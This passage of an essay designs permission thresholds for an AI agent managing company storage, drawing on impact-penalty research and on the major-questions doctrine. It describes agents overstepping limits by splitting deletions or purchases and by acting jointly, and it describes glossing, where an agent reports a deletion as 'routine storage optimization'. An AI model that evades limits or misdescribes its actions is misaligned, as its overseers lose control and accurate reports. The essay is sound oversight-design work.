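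| Action | Much money at stake? | Hard to undo? | Many people affected? | New for the company? | New access or powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | No | No | No | No | No |
| Move old logs | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delete the customer archive | Depends what counts | Yes | Yes, indirectly | Yes | No |
| Cancel the storage contract | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every test lets the agent delete the temporary files and gives at least some reason to stop it from canceling the contract. The tests differ on the logs and the archive.

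The amount of money involved is a poor test of whether either action is large. By that test, moving the logs is large, even though the company can move them back next week. Deleting the archive is large only if the agent counts the $50,000 that missing records might cost, rather than the $240 a year that deletion would save. The agent can look up the saving but has to guess the loss, so it may well give the saving too much weight.

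Defining a large action by the number of people it affects would include one involving the archive, which holds thousands of customers' records. But it would also include correcting a spelling mistake on the company's home page, and it would exclude deleting the key to the backups.

A test based on past practice flags deleting the logs only because it hasn't been done before. The test also gets weaker with use, because if the agent wrongly deletes one archive and nobody notices, the next deletion looks like established practice.

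The test for new access doesn't catch deleting the archive, because the agent can already delete files in that folder. It is still useful because it catches steps the other tests might miss. For example, an agent that gives itself an administrator's password spends no money, affects nobody that day, and can give the password up later, but any mistake it makes while it has the password could do much more damage.

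Reversibility handles the logs and the archive best, but it is less simple than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing a step: a complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Canceling the contract fails the second, because the provider would have to agree to a new one. Sending a customer list to the wrong address fails the third, even if the agent deletes the message a minute later.

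Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes, ranging from tools that only read to tools whose effects nobody can undo. Labels based on the tool makers' descriptions, such as "read-only" or "destructive", differed from theirs for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI model's suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. The review shows that two careful readings of "reversible" can differ, but it wasn't independent, so it doesn't show which labels are right.

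Their experiments also show that undoing a step can cause new harm. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased a colleague's later edits. A step that the company could at first reverse cleanly may therefore be harder to reverse a few days later.

Even reading can remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies agents that lose the chance to make a change by looking at something first, and notes that recent tests of side effects treat reading as, at worst, a wasted call. If the storage agent opens the archive, it may reset its last-used date, which was the main evidence that nobody needed the archive.

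A company could combine several tests. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades harmful actions from 0 to 6. A reversible action affecting only the user gets a 2, an irreversible one a 3, one that reaches other people a 4, and one that grants new access a 5. A series of steps that grow more severe gets a 6. Three AI models graded the same records and agreed closely, with an agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. These effects, like the acts on a list of reserved powers, are easier to recognize than importance is.

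However, agreement on the order doesn't make it sensible. On this scale, giving an outsider access to a lunch menu would rank above permanently deleting the company's own records. The company could keep the questions but drop the ranking, and require permission whenever a step is irreversible or extends the agent's access. It could also set a spending limit for purchases, where the amount is easy to see.

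### Earlier attempts to measure side effects

AI researchers tried to measure the size of an action well before language models began managing files. Like Russell, they worried about what an agent's goal left out. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati trace the idea to low-impact AI proposals from around 2016 and 2017, which would penalize large or irreversible changes. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a 2021 method that learns reversibility from the order of events. An agent that often sees vases break but never sees broken ones become whole can learn that breaking a vase is irreversible.

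Turner and colleagues generalized relative reachability in 2020 as attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a main goal and a set of side goals. For each side goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best long-run score the agent could still achieve on that goal after taking action a in situation s. The penalty adds up how far the action changes those scores compared with a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing:

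Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent then maximizes its reward for the main goal, R, minus a share of the penalty:

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) can be the sum of the baseline scores, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it would also penalize taking an administrator's password.

Suppose the storage agent has three side goals (answering an audit, investigating a fault and restoring the website) and could score 10 on each if it did nothing. Deleting the archive reduces the audit score to 0. Moving the logs slightly slows fault investigation and reduces that score to 9. Each action earns a reward of 6 for lowering the bill, and doing nothing earns 0.

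| Caution (λ) | Value of moving the logs | Value of deleting the archive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9 | 5 |
| 30 | 5 | −4 |
| 300 | −4 | −94 |

At 30, the agent moves the logs and keeps the archive, as the company would want. At 3 it moves the logs and deletes the archive, and at 300 it does neither. The method includes no way of arriving at 30, which is one of three limits that Overman and Bayati identify. The other two are that it guarantees nothing about how often the agent will do harm, and that somebody has to calculate the best achievable score for every side goal. That calculation is possible in a small simulated world but hardly for a company. The choice of side goals matters too, because deleting the archive would incur no penalty if none of them depended on old customer records.

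Overman and Bayati replace the calculated scores with ratings from a group of reviewers, and adjust λ after each outcome so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes approaches a chosen target. Like correcting an agent's stated confidence, this works for frequent, minor mistakes but not for the loss of a company's archive, which can happen only once.

Other recent work has mostly narrowed the question from how an agent affects the whole world to whether someone can undo a particular step. *POLAR* (2026) looks for later actions that would reverse a proposed one and scores how fully they would do so, from 0 to 1. A partly reversible step gets a partial score, and one that permanently uses something up gets 0. *POLAR* also adds up the losses over a sequence of actions, because an agent can do a great deal of harm through small steps alone.

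### Four ways around the limit

Suppose the company requires permission to delete more than 1,000 files at once. The agent can avoid this limit by deleting the archive 1,000 files at a time. Hemel calls this "slicing" when government agencies do it, and describes three other ways they might avoid the major questions doctrine.

An agency "slices" when it divides one rule into several under the same statute. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued its eviction ban as five orders of one to four months each, and the Supreme Court struck it down only after the fifth. An agency "lumps" when it combines powers from different statutes. Within a year of losing the student debt case, the Biden administration announced that it had canceled $167 billion of debt through smaller measures under other laws. A storage agent could lump by deleting part of the archive as duplicates, part as old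 logs and the rest as temporary files.

"Glossing" changes only how an action is described. The head of the disease agency called the last eviction order "new" and "tailored", although it covered about 90 percent of the population. An agent that reported deleting the archive as "routine storage optimization" would be glossing. "Bypassing" means acting without issuing formal rules, for instance through guidance or lawsuits. The storage agent would be bypassing if it set the archive to expire automatically, which the list of reserved powers already rules out.

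An agency that takes a smaller step may be complying with the doctrine rather than evading it. Hemel points out that if an agency wants to regulate 26 industries and settles for one, the doctrine has stopped it from regulating the other 25. There is no clear point between one and 26 at which compliance becomes avoidance, and even the officials involved may not know how far the doctrine influenced them. The company can largely ignore the agent's motive, but it needs to know whether the combined result of the agent's actions would have required permission.

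Splitting is also much easier for an AI agent, which can send a thousand delete commands almost as easily as one. A federal agency has to do separate paperwork and usually get separate approvals for each rule, which discourages it from issuing ten rules where one would do.

Other areas of law already have rules against splitting. It is illegal to break up a cash transaction to stay below the $10,000 level at which banks must report it, and tax authorities can treat a series of steps as one transaction. *Major Questions Avoidance and Anti-Avoidance* notes that environmental law bars agencies from dividing a project to make its effects look smaller.

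Hemel considers two versions of such a rule for major questions. In one, a court would step in at the first small rule and ask what else the same reading of the statute would allow. The Supreme Court arguably did this in *Utility Air*, since the EPA planned to regulate only the largest of the millions of sources that its reading covered. Usually, though, judges would have to imagine rules that don't exist yet. Challengers would also take a risk, because they would have to argue that the agency's power was very broad and could then lose if the court decided that the total wasn't major.

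Alternatively, a court could wait and judge the later rules together with the earlier ones. It would then have to decide which rules belong together, and a ruling in one industry's case might not help other industries. The ruling could also come too late, after people had been vaccinated or power plants had installed new equipment.

The early version is more practical for the storage agent than for a court. If "nobody has opened it for two years" justifies deleting one customer file, the agent can list every other file the same reason covers. If the list is the whole archive, the agent needs permission before deleting the first file.

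### Forty purchases of $450

An agent with a limit on each step also needs a limit on the total. For example, an agent that may spend up to $500 per purchase without asking can make forty purchases of $450 and spend $18,000. Adding a limit of $2,000 a month would stop it after four such purchases, at $1,800.

An agent can exceed a limit without trying to evade it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office agent with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases, which each pass the $100 check but total $270, exceeding the daily limit. Better checks on single purchases wouldn't help, because no purchase is wrong on its own.

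A limit on a total can also fail if the system checks the total too early. In another of their examples, an insurer must refer any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The system finds $210,000 and approves an automatic quote. A later document adds $75,000, but the system doesn't check the total again. The storage company's system should therefore check the total immediately before each payment or deletion, using the final amount.

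An agent can also get around a limit by spending just before and just after it resets. If a $2,000 limit resets on the first of each month, the agent can spend $1,800 on the last day of March and another $1,800 the next morning. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for AI agents, uses rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals instead. It also reserves the money as soon as it approves a request, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use the same remaining allowance.

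The company could count how many files without a backup the agent deletes over a rolling month. A count wouldn't protect a single vital file, so it can only supplement the rule on irreversible steps.

### Splitting among many agents

When several agents share a job, they can exceed a limit together even if each one stays within its own. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave three agents a shared limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded it in all five trials, using about three times as many runs as allowed. When the agents were shown the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four trials out of five. They never exceeded it when the software kept the count and refused the 21st run. Five trials are too few for a precise rate, but the last result wasn't due to chance, because the agents had no way to exceed the limit.

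*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated the problem with fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, while their company could tolerate $250,000 of possible losses a day. A warning of rising prices gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the losses that remained after refunds and cancellations averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With a thousand agents, the losses reached 48 times the limit.

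Mohammadi's remedy is a shared account that charges each order for the loss likely to remain after recovery and refuses any order that would put the account over the limit. No run with correct charges exceeded the limit. But the account admitted only 14 percent of the orders prompted by the warning, and ordinary orders afterward had to wait for the next period. Letting someone approve a limited number of extra orders allowed 93 percent of those later orders to go ahead, but added $75,000 in recorded risk.

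The account limits losses reliably only if its charges are accurate. When Mohammadi set them at half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32 percent of runs. A charge for the customer archive would be largely a guess, so the company would do better to require separate permission for it.

Agents that hand work to other agents need one more safeguard. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, any allowance an agent gives a helper is deducted from the agent's own. A storage agent with $2,000 to spend could therefore start ten helpers with $200 each, but not ten with $2,000 each.

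### When doing nothing is the large decision

Suppose the storage contract renews for three years at midnight unless the company cancels it. Canceling looks like a large action on every test, but letting the contract renew doesn't, because the agent has done nothing, even though renewal may commit the company to more money. Attainable utility preservation has the same problem if its baseline is inaction, since doing nothing then has a penalty of zero by definition. Levin similarly criticizes the Court for warning against agencies that do too much without showing comparable concern for "agency underreach".

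The best reply is that a permission rule doesn't have to treat inaction as harmless. Overman and Bayati let the baseline be whichever action does the least known harm. The company could likewise require its agent to report any deadline after which the company would lose a choice. An agent that reads the contract in March can ask then about a June renewal. If nobody answers, it could request a one-month extension, provided the company has authorized that in advance.

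A low threshold has the opposite problem of sending trivial matters to the principal. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of 1,209 harmless runs and counted 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per run. That was slightly more than under a cruder rule based on whether a step reads or writes. At the same rate, an agent that completed 200 jobs a day would make about 315 requests. Answering them at a minute each would take more than five hours, and the principal would soon approve them automatically.

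Raising the threshold would reduce the number of requests but would also let through more steps that nobody can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests the better option of changing the tools so that fewer steps are irreversible. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, saving copies of files removed only one request from the harmless runs, but the copies covered only additions to files. Deletion is a more promising case. The storage company could make its delete command move files to a holding folder for 90 days. The agent could then clear out ordinary files without asking, and a person would review the folder before anything was permanently deleted. If the archive ended up there by mistake, keeping it in the cheapest class of storage for those 90 days would cost about $60.
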